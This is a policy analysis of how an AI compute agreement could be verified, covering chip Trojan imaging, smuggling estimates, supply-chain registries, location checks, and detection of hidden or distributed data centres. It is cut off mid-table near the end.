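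Measuring power draw or electromagnetic emissions can reveal extra circuits if there are enough of them. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) says these measurements typically miss Trojans more than three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the original design. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so by that rule an addition would need at least 8 million to 80 million transistors to be detectable. One of Petrie's security blocks has 40,000, which is at least 200 times too few. The rule is more than ten years old and didn't come from AI chips, but with a margin that wide, a swap of two or three cells is very unlikely to be detected. Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine electrical tests because they're cheap and leave the chip intact, but warn that a Trojan with a rare enough trigger can get past them.

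Photographing the circuits directly would be better, ideally without destroying the chip. X-rays can resolve them, but so far only with a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building. Infrared light passes through silicon and needs simpler equipment, but the images are too coarse to show individual cells. They should still show whether a package has the wrong chip inside, so infrared is a plausible test for decoys.

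To examine a chip in detail, inspectors have to destroy it. They grind or etch away its layers and photograph them with a scanning electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to speed the work up, such as removing different layers from different copies of the chip at the same time, using machines with many electron beams, or scanning only the security components.

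Splitting the layers among copies works if the factory altered every chip, since all the copies are alike, but it works badly if chips were altered one at a time. If inspectors examine one layer in each of 100 chips, and the alteration affects a single layer, each check of an altered chip has a 1% chance of finding it. With 10% of the chips altered, inspectors would need 2,995 checks, compared with 29 if they examined every layer of each chip.

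Destructive sampling is also not yet routine. Ansari describes a framework for AI audits in which the highest of four levels includes short-notice inspections and destructive tests of hardware samples. The researchers who proposed it do not think that level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

### A blind test of chip imaging

The best measurements of how well imaging finds altered circuits come from an experiment by Puschner, Moos, Becker and their co-workers (2022) on four chips with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. An outside factory had already made the chips, so a red team made small changes to the digital layouts instead, according to All About Circuits. A blue team then tried to find every difference between the layouts and the chips, without knowing what to look for or where.

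The blue team took thousands of images of the lowest layers of each chip and used software to compare them with the plans. The software raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, according to *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips*. It found every swap of one standard cell for another on the three older chips, but only half of the swaps on the 28-nanometre chip.

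Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, blamed part of this on image quality. In CASA's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, he suggested that taking the images in a clean room, with microscopes made for photographing chips, would give better results, and that machine learning might find the missed changes.

Dorschel and colleagues, who include several members of the original team, later analysed the same images to check whether he was right. Their method uses the vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots. For each type of cell, the software lines up 50 examples and keeps the dots that appear in most of them, which removes dirt and noise. It then compares each cell on the chip with the resulting patterns for all similar cell types, and flags the cell if another type fits clearly better than the one in the plans.

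Their counts for the original swaps, six on each chip, were:

| Feature size | Original method: swaps found | Original method: false alarms | New method: swaps found | New method: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The improvement is real, but 24 swaps are a small test. Even if the swaps were a fair sample of possible alterations, detecting six out of six would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 61%. The new method also produced thousands of false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip, where bright spots in the images resembled vias.

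The red team picked its swaps more or less at random, whereas a knowledgeable attacker, such as a state, could pick cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions. They found five pairs with identical via patterns on the 28-nanometre chip and one each on the 90- and 40-nanometre chips. In most of these pairs, the cells do opposite things, such as passing a signal on unchanged and inverting it. When they simulated swaps of the five 28-nanometre pairs, their method missed a large share of them. Sharper pictures wouldn't help much if the cells have the same pattern.

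The researchers expect lookalikes to become more common as features shrink, though they have data from only one chip at 28 nanometres. Petrie says AI accelerators are below 7 nanometres. None of these experiments gives a detection rate for an accelerator.

Scale would be another problem, because the original method produced about one false alarm per 3,000 cells. If only a tenth of an H100's 80 billion transistors were in standard cells of four transistors each, inspecting those two billion cells would produce more than 600,000 false alarms at that rate. Comparing several chips would remove many of these, since dirt falls in different places on each chip while a factory-wide Trojan is always in the same place. Alterations made to one chip at a time would be harder to tell apart from false alarms, because inspectors couldn't count on finding the same alteration in a second chip.

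The analysis itself takes little labour. Dorschel and colleagues needed two to four hours of manual review for each chip type and at most about a day of computing on a laptop, not counting the time spent preparing and photographing the samples.

If designers avoid lookalike cells, an attacker can still put one into the chip, but it will no longer resemble the cell it replaces. The researchers redesigned their 28-nanometre processor without the five pairs, which increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An agreement could require this of new accelerators, but that wouldn't help with the millions already in use.

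An attacker at the factory could alter a chip without changing its pattern of vias, for example by changing the doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. Special imaging can reveal this, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip. *Two Countermeasures* cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, just above the transistors, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

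### When the inspected state designed the chip

All the imaging experiments assume that the plans can be trusted and that somebody altered the chip after the designer had finished. Most work on defending layouts makes the same assumptions. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes an exercise in which four teams with 23 chip designers analysed layouts and fixed their weak spots to keep Trojans out, while three experts played the attackers.

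A verifier could reasonably trust the plans if its own country's companies designed the chips. It could then compare sampled chips with a reference it already holds. But if the inspected state's own company designed the chip, the plans might already include a backdoor, and the manufactured chip would match them.

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors checking such a chip have to confirm that its physical layout matches the declared layout, that the declared layout matches the declared circuit, and that the circuit contains no backdoor. The physical comparison can build on reverse engineering, which chip companies already use to investigate failures and patent disputes. Inspectors could instead regenerate the layout from the circuit description, but modern design software can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores to design a single chip and doesn't always give the same result twice.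 Baker and colleagues list reliably matching a scanned layout to its design description as an unsolved research problem.

Checking a whole accelerator's design for backdoors would be even harder. The verifier could limit the search to the security module, which is small, and perhaps use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a circuit does only what its specification allows. It would also have to confirm that the module controls the rest of the chip, because the state could otherwise include a secure module that has no effect on the chip's operation.

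Inspectors need to check firmware separately, because corrupted firmware can produce false evidence that it is genuine. To detect the most sophisticated tampering, they may need to scan the part of the chip that stores the first code it runs. That scan covers only the firmware in the sampled chip at that moment, so on-chip verification would also need evidence that the state hadn't replaced the firmware afterwards, such as a counter that records any time the chip runs without approved firmware.

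The state would have to hand over much of its chip design for any of this to work. Baker and colleagues consider that less of an obstacle than it sounds, because much of the intellectual property in leading AI chips has reportedly already been stolen. If inspectors found a flaw built into the hardware, the remaining options would be to stop using the chips or verify the work by methods that don't depend on them.

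## Where would the chips for an undeclared cluster come from?

An undeclared cluster would need thousands of accelerators hidden from inspectors. A state could hold back chips that its companies bought before the agreement, smuggle chips in from abroad, divert some of its own factories' output before anyone counts it, or replace declared chips with decoys and move the real ones to the cluster. It would probably prefer the first three sources if it could keep those chips off the registry, because it then wouldn't need decoys that pass inspectors' tests.

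### How many chips have smugglers moved into China?

Of these sources, only smuggling has a substantial public record. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The fullest estimate of how much got through is in *Diversion and resale*, which the research institute Epoch AI published in April 2026. Epoch estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of the AI computing power in China, about 3% of the world's, and roughly what Elon Musk's xAI had at the time.

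Smuggled chips must be diverted from a legitimate supply chain and then sold in China, so Epoch estimated the total in two ways, one based on diversion and one based on sales in China. For the first, it added up public allegations from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed, and got about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then lowered this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised the result to account for undetected smuggling.

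The estimate of total smuggling depends most on the share assumed to have been detected. Epoch's median guess is that journalists and investigators have noticed about a quarter of the traffic, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a larger share of chip smuggling than drug smuggling to be detected, because an investigator who catches a repeat offender also learns about the earlier deals. But the plausible range is wide, from 10% to either 60% or 80% in different parts of the report. If 150,000 H100e from the public cases did reach China, the true total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and 250,000 at 60%.

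To estimate resales, Epoch multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and nearly 100 shops a month later. Epoch used a range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, with most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added roughly a fifth for buyers who don't use vendors.

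The diversion method gives a median of 530,000 H100e and the resale method 700,000. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both methods use some of the same cases. Averaging them also produces a narrower range than either method alone, which overstates the precision if both contain errors from the same press reports. The other published estimates are not independent either. Epoch modelled its resale calculation on work for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, which estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Another analyst's total of 452,000 H100e started from the same work. CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

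### The cases behind the estimate

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the 282,000 H100e. Epoch attributes 141,000 to servers that a group allegedly diverted from Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, and 111,000 to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

In the first case, prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that brokers repacked many of them in unmarked boxes for China. Prosecutors give a firm date and value only for shipments worth about $510 million in the spring of 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. One broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to three conspiracy charges and obstruction of justice. The other two defendants haven't pleaded guilty, and prosecutors haven't charged the company.

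The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reported that, according to the indictment, Sun also helped stage "dummy" servers in December 2025 for a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect the real machines, which were already in China. Prosecutors say the thousands of dummies did not work and that the brokers moved labels and serial-number stickers to make them pass as real. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded the preparations.

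The Megaspeed figure comes from the gap between the processors the company imported, at least 136,000 from Nvidia, and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia later catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch allows for anywhere from none to all of the missing 50,000 having reached China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reports that the company's ownership network may have ties to China.

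C4ADS also searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for smaller deals. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At the price the universities paid, those shipments would contain fewer than 500 chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow, because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. But the chips it found in these records come to less than a thousandth of Epoch's median. The large cases came to light through criminal investigations and reporters with inside sources.

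None of these totals includes chips that Chinese companies use abroad. CBS News found that some American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to other firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November now requires licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. An agreement would face a similar problem, because a cheating state could hide a cluster in a country that never signed and doesn't admit inspectors.

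### Why past smuggling is a poor guide to an agreement

While this trade grew, no foreign inspector had the right to enter a Chinese data centre and compare the serial numbers in its racks with Nvidia's sales records. Smugglers only had to get the chips across the border, and buyers could use them openly. Under an agreement, buyers would also have to hide the chips for years.

American enforcement was weak as well. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) criticises the Trump administration for abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of export controls, and issuing less binding guidance. Sellers had little reason to look closely. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger an on-site visit by Nvidia staff, but they came to make sure the equipment had been installed properly. Epoch lists that order among the chips that smugglers moved.

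On both counts, an agreement should make smuggling harder. But the known smugglers were mostly traders who wanted customers, and Chinese law doesn't forbid selling chips that are under American export controls, so they advertised online and reporters could contact them. A government that wanted chips for a secret cluster wouldn't need to advertise, and could use a few intermediaries and pay well above the market price. FDD notes that procurement documents already show the Chinese military buying Nvidia chips, reportedly for units that work on nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and war games.

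The 660,000 H100e are also scattered among companies rather than gathered in a hidden cluster. One vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. To use these chips together, the state would have to take them from companies that already rely on them, and many engineers would notice.

### Chips that already exist

A state that expects an agreement can buy chips through an obscure company a year ahead. It violates nothing until it leaves those chips out of its declaration, and by then the purchase may be hard to trace.

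In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China move almost all AI chips into data centres that both can audit. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide easily, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, would lead to the others.

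Customer records identify the first buyer, but not necessarily the current owner. In the Super Micro case, the manufacturer's records would have led an inspector to a company in Southeast Asia and a warehouse full of dummies. Finding the real chips would then have depended on brokers' records, intelligence or the Chinese government's help. Most Chinese companies might be willing to declare smuggled chips, since owning them isn't a crime in China, but a government planning to cheat could tell them not to.

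The project's own modelling puts the share of the world's AI computing power that China could secretly acquire at between 0.1% and 1.4% (an 80% confidence interval) if it started a year before the agreement. The 98.5% that Alexander reports leaves 1.5%, just above the top of this range, so it looks like a cautious figure rather than a central estimate. The range assumes that both sides act competently, and it counts only what China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

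The project's range depends heavily on its assumption about American competence. Epoch's median estimate of chips smuggled by the end of 2025 is about 3% of the world's stock, more than twice the top of the project's range. Better enforcement and access to Chinese sites would presumably account for the difference, but nobody has yet tried either on this scale.

Alexander first describes the 1.5% as a share of all existing chips, but later writes that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be under inspection, which treats it as a share of China's chips. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If 1.5% of the world's stock were untraced and all of it were in China, it would be about a sixth of China's stock.

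### A small share of a large stock

Epoch's median also implies a world stock of about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's scenario has about 200 million at the start of 2029. Even a very thorough search of stocks that large would leave many chips unaccounted for:

| World stock | 0.1% untraced | 0.5% untraced | 1.5% untraced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million H100e (end of 2025) | 22,000 | 110,000 | 330,000 |
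| 200 million H100e (start of 2029, projected) | 200,000 | 1 million | 3 million |

To leave fewer than 5,000 H100e untraced, the governments would have to find 99.98% of the 2025 stock, or 99.9975% of the projected one. No tracing effort is likely to achieve that. An agreement that set its threshold at a few thousand chips would have to rely on finding clusters after someone had built them, or on the difficulty of bringing the chips together. The cheating state wouldn't have all the untraced chips, since some would be broken and others would be scattered in small numbers across universities, companies and third countries.

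The project's median estimate for a covert Chinese programme is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance of detection. One branch of the scenario assumes 500,000. Either would be far above the threshold for large-scale work, but the forecasters expect the programme to progress slowly because the declared world would have hundreds of times as much computing power. According to Alexander, they calculated that a state with a hidden 1.5% of computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

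That argument depends on the declared stock continuing to grow. In the discussion of the plan, one critic suggested that governments should instead dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. A member of the project replied that 100,000 hidden processors wouldn't give a state much advantage under Plan A but might under the critic's proposal, because everyone else would have so few.

A hidden stock of chips shrinks over time if the state can't replenish it. The same critic believed, without citing data, that most of these processors fail after about five years of use. Even if only a tenth failed each year, a hidden stock of 300,000 would fall to about 177,000 after five years. The state could slow this by keeping some chips in storage as spares, but then it would have fewer to run. The longer the agreement lasted, the more pressure the state would face to smuggle in new chips or make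 them in its own factories.

### Counting chips from wafer to data centre

The chain of custody for a new chip can start in the factory, while the chip is still part of a wafer. Few factories can make AI chips. Alexander names TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC as examples, and argues that all such factories are in the United States, China or countries that depend on them. A country without one would have to smuggle or hold back existing chips. China could also divert chips from its own production, and it would control the factory's records and staff.

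A factory prints many dies, the rectangles of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, on each wafer. Inspectors can count the wafers going in but can't tell from that how many working dies come out, because every batch includes faulty ones. If a factory processes 20,000 wafers a year, with room for 60 large dies on each, and reports that half the dies work, it declares 600,000. If 55% actually work, it has another 60,000 that appear in the records only as scrap. To catch this, inspectors would have to watch the electrical tests or take charge of the rejected dies.

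Memory use gives a separate estimate of how many AI accelerators a state has made, because each design needs a fixed number of stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If a state's packaging plants use six million stacks and each accelerator takes six, the state should have a million accelerators. If it declares only 900,000, it has to explain the other 600,000 stacks. This comparison fails if the state already has undeclared parts in storage. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, the Chinese company Huawei stockpiled dies and HBM before American controls on them took effect. An opening declaration would therefore have to list parts as well as finished chips.

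At the packaging stage, a plant joins the die to its memory. This is the natural point to register the accelerator, because it is now complete and can carry an electronic identity. At this stage too, a plant could report good units as damaged. An ordinary accelerator would work without a registry entry, so only an inspector would notice that the entry was missing.

Another company then builds the accelerators into servers, and after that inspectors mostly see them closed. The registry has to record which chips are in which server, because otherwise a server with the right label could contain anything. The Super Micro servers disappeared after this stage, while passing through a buyer, a warehouse and several brokers.

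A registry is meant to make those transfers visible. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the version in Plan A, under which chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. It compares this with American rules for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspection. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI chip smuggling into China* also recommends a chip registry. Leasing is harder to track than resale because the chip can stay in the same rack with the same owner while somebody else controls what it does.

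The registry could leave out phones and personal computers, at least at first. Alexander cites the project's estimate that training one leading model would require linking 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could do secretly.

The last stage is the data centre, where inspectors check a random sample of the racks against the registry. The state could also obtain chips by overreporting failures. If 5% of a million accelerators fail each year and the state claims that 6% did, it gains 10,000 working chips a year without using decoys. The verifier could prevent this by requiring the state to hand over each dead accelerator before removing it from the registry.

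Errors add up along the supply chain. If the verifier lost track of only 0.25% of the chips at each of six stages, it would miss about 1.5% overall, as many as the AI Futures Project's search of existing chips would miss. The verifier can reduce this loss by comparing counts from different stages, as with the dies and the memory, because the state would then have to falsify both counts consistently.

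A state could avoid the chain by building a secret chip factory. It would need specialised equipment that few companies make, so the verifier would want to track that too. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the most important of these machines, expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China. The verifier would need to count the machines already in China at the start, as it would the chips.

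### Would location rules close the gaps?

No US law currently requires AI chips to report their location, but one may soon. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that shows whether they have been diverted. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers must still pass the defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

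The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspections, company attestations and "pings", which locate a chip by signal delay, so it would not necessarily require a tracking signal. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

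It is disputed whether pings are practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. According to The American Bazaar, Nvidia has already built software that customers can install to monitor the condition of their chips, and it roughly indicates a chip's location by the same method.

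Location rules would help an agreement most with chips whose owners are willing to keep them online. A chip in a hidden cluster wouldn't reply, but if a registry expected a reply from every chip, inspectors would have the missing chip's serial number and last known location. They would also have to follow up many innocent failures, such as broken chips or chips in storage.

An American law also wouldn't cover chips that Chinese companies design and make, and chips smuggled into China before it took effect would have no way to report their location. Beijing also distrusts location checks. TRT World reported that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. An agreement would need a location check that neither government controls alone, and China would have to put it on its own chips too.

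## Could a hidden cluster be found once it is running?

A chip that never responds to a location check still needs electricity, cooling and somebody to repair it. Each of these leaves traces, which are easiest to find when a state keeps all its undeclared chips in one place.

### One large site

Meta's data centre at Eagle Mountain, Utah, shows roughly how much power a large cluster needs. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* puts its capacity at 151,000 H100e and its IT power, the power that the computing equipment itself draws, at 133 megawatts (MW), or about 880 watts per H100e. Epoch AI thinks smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. If a state gathered that many at one site, the equipment would draw about 580 MW at the same ratio. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20% to 50%, so the total would be between 700 and 870 MW.

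Power use per H100e depends on which chips a site uses. Among the four largest sites by computing capacity in Epoch AI's catalogue, three draw between 810 and 850 watts per H100e, but Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws almost 1,270. At those rates, 660,000 H100e would need between 530 and 840 MW. Uncertainty about the amount of smuggled compute affects the power estimate more. At Eagle Mountain's ratio, the low end of Epoch's estimate (290,000 H100e) would draw about 255 MW, and the high end (1.6 million) about 1,400 MW.

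A 580 MW site would rank fifth among the 96 AI data centres in the catalogue by both capacity and power. It would use as much electricity as a fair-sized city (New York City's demand peaks at about 11,000 MW). Under Epoch's cost model, the land, buildings and power equipment would cost about $7 billion, excluding chips and servers.

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is usually too big to put indoors. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres from above by a combination of cooling units with fans on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. A large building with nothing but trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. These rules come mostly from American sites, but in China and the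 United Arab Emirates, substations are often inside ordinary-looking buildings.

Construction is visible months or years before any chip runs. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse, but frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were finished. Suppliers and officials also reveal sites. Epoch has used a contractor's remarks about its work for Meta, a grid operator's list of large new loads, and the air-quality permits that American data centres need for their diesel generators. Ordinary signs can show that a site is running. At Eagle Mountain, many of the cooling fans left coloured motion streaks in a satellite image and cars stood outside the entrances of two buildings, so Epoch concluded that both were operating.

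### From cooling fans to a count of chips

Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity from its cooling plant. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units, and measure the fans. From the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, they estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They multiply this by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting, which gives the IT power. They then divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, to get the number of chips.

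One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model put the cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by the water flow stated in a permit. Judging by product specifications, the model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch had another estimate, the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of it, though Epoch had tuned the model on the same data. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model returned 1.5 GW, which they rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size.

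Estimating the number of chips from power is less reliable, because the analysts usually can't tell which chips are in the racks. They infer the type from records of what the owner had bought by the time the site opened. An undeclared site would have no such records, so inspectors would have to consider every plausible chip. At the ratios of the four large sites above, 133 MW could correspond to anywhere from about 105,000 to 164,000 H100e.

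That range would matter for compute accounting but hardly matters here, since either figure is far above a threshold of a few thousand chips. The difference between counting chips and finding a site also helps with a dispute the Federation of American Scientists describes. In 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about how many chips a data centre holds, which type they are, or how much power they use. The federation's author accepts that the images can't show chips but defends them as a check on visible infrastructure and rough capacity. A verifier looking for an undeclared site mainly needs to know that it exists, and can leave the counting to inspectors.

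### Sites that nobody was hiding

Epoch AI, a small research group working from public sources, estimates that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. In November 2025 the figure was about 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The missing capacity doesn't consist only of sites that Epoch tried and failed to find, because Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States.

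But the owners of these sites were cooperative or indifferent. Epoch usually learns that a site exists from company announcements, news reports, databases or social media, and only then turns to the images. It found Amazon's data centres in Mississippi after the *New York Times* had reported on them. The search was short because analysts already knew the county. They looked for cleared land in satellite pictures, then matched the buildings to an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. A state hiding a cluster would publish no permits and announce nothing, and might jail anyone who posted about it.

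Images covering all of China would be affordable, but it would be hard to decide which buildings in them to investigate. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 per square kilometre, so one full set would start at roughly $144 million.

The closest thing to a test of searching without tips comes from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s. They conclude that sites of that size are still mostly detectable if they aren't deliberately concealed, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect.

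They attribute this to the cooling equipment. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. In an American survey, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A building of 2,000 square metres can hold 10,000 H100e, but a row of cooling towers beside it would look odd. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units, a type found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

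Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. False alarms would also make the search harder. If a country had a million industrial buildings and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have to check 1,000 false leads along with any real sites.

A large data centre can also lack the usual signs even when no one is trying to hide it. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans on the outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

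### Underground, underwater or inside a factory

No published test shows how well these detection methods work against a state that builds a site to escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that deliberate concealment could hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e, though the larger number would be difficult. They call the evidence on concealment thin, so the range is best read as an informed opinion.

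Putting a data centre underground hides the building but not its heat, which still has to leave as warm air or water. Scher and Thiergart point out that intelligence agencies already use geophysical sensors to detect underground construction and could use them to look for data centres. Detecting a tunnel wouldn't reveal its purpose, however, and a country with many mines would have many tunnels to explain.

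A disguised industrial site would be easier to build. Lorries could deliver the equipment and staff could come and go as they would at any factory. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking in infrared for buildings whose temperature hardly changes through the day, since AI chips run around the clock, but so do smelters and chemical plants. Electricity records have the same weakness, because a constant load of 10 MW could belong to a paper mill, a cryptocurrency mine or a university campus. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW.

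A verifier could also compare a factory's electricity use with its output. Making a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours. If a smelter were secretly passing 580 MW to a cluster, it would appear to use enough electricity to make about 360,000 tonnes a year more than it shipped. A verifier with trade and production figures could notice a gap of that size. For a 10 MW cluster the gap would be about 6,000 tonnes, which a large smelter could pass off as inefficiency.

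The sea is the most carefully studied place to hide a cluster. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could train a leading model using 100,000 H100e on the seabed. They estimate that such a cluster would draw 150 to 200 MW, which existing undersea cables could easily supply, and that seawater would cool it well. The largest underwater data center project now running, near Shanghai, was using 2.3 MW in May 2026 and isn't fully submerged.

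The main obstacle to running a cluster in a sealed capsule would be repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Common faults in the network links require someone to reseat a connector or clean dust off a fibre, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. A state could install spare links and chips instead, but that would be expensive and slow.

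Teague and colleagues also examined how a cluster running under the sea might be detected. In most coastal waters, currents would disperse its heat before the surface warmed by more than the natural variation. Microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers, but only from about 5 to 20 kilometres away, which usually means inside the state's territorial waters, and a ship, wind farm or pumping station could produce the same tone. Construction would be much harder to hide, because only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the kind of power cable needed, and few shipyards can make large pressure vessels. The group therefore considers the sea a less likely hiding place than a mine or an ordinary industrial building.

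All of these hiding places are easiest to spot during construction, which gives a state a reason to finish building before an agreement begins. But satellite companies keep their old images, so a verifier that later became suspicious of a building could look back at its construction, even if nobody had a reason to watch the site at the time.

### Splitting the cluster

A state could also avoid having a large site by dividing 580 MW among 100 buildings, each of which would draw less than the 10 MW at which Clymer's program began to fail. Training normally requires all the chips to be close together because they exchange enormous amounts of data at every step, but newer methods relax that requirement. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites average their changes, so much less data has to travel between them.

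Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, asked how far someone could get with such methods if every site was too small to need registering. Rahman set the registration threshold at 16 H100e per site, the strictest anyone has proposed, which comes from an agreement drafted by Rahman's colleagues at MIRI. Rahman assumed that the sites were connected by ordinary home internet, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre, and that a verifier was actively looking for signs of cheating in power use, satellite images and internet traffic, and through inspections.

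Rahman also needed a limit on how long the training could last. If hardware, software and budgets keep improving, a run that takes too long will lose to one that starts later with better equipment. The longest worthwhile run, in years, is:

**T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)**

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending, each expressed as a natural logarithm. At recent growth rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that an agreement would slow growth to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, which raises T to 740 days. An agreement that slowed the field would therefore also give cheaters more time to finish, although somebody might catch them during the extra months. Cutting the duration to six months would reduce the computation but leave it well above the proposed limits.

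The results come from a simulator that estimates how much computation a single large data centre would need to do the same work as the chips spread across many sites. It starts with the computation the chips perform and subtracts losses for copies of the model drifting apart, for compressing the data sent between sites, and for averaging changes from many sites. It then makes a further deduction for model quality, because a small site can hold only a fairly small model, and training a small model with more and more computation brings diminishing returns.

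| Training computation (operations) | Cost of hardware | Computation that would give equal quality at one well-planned site |
|---|---|---|
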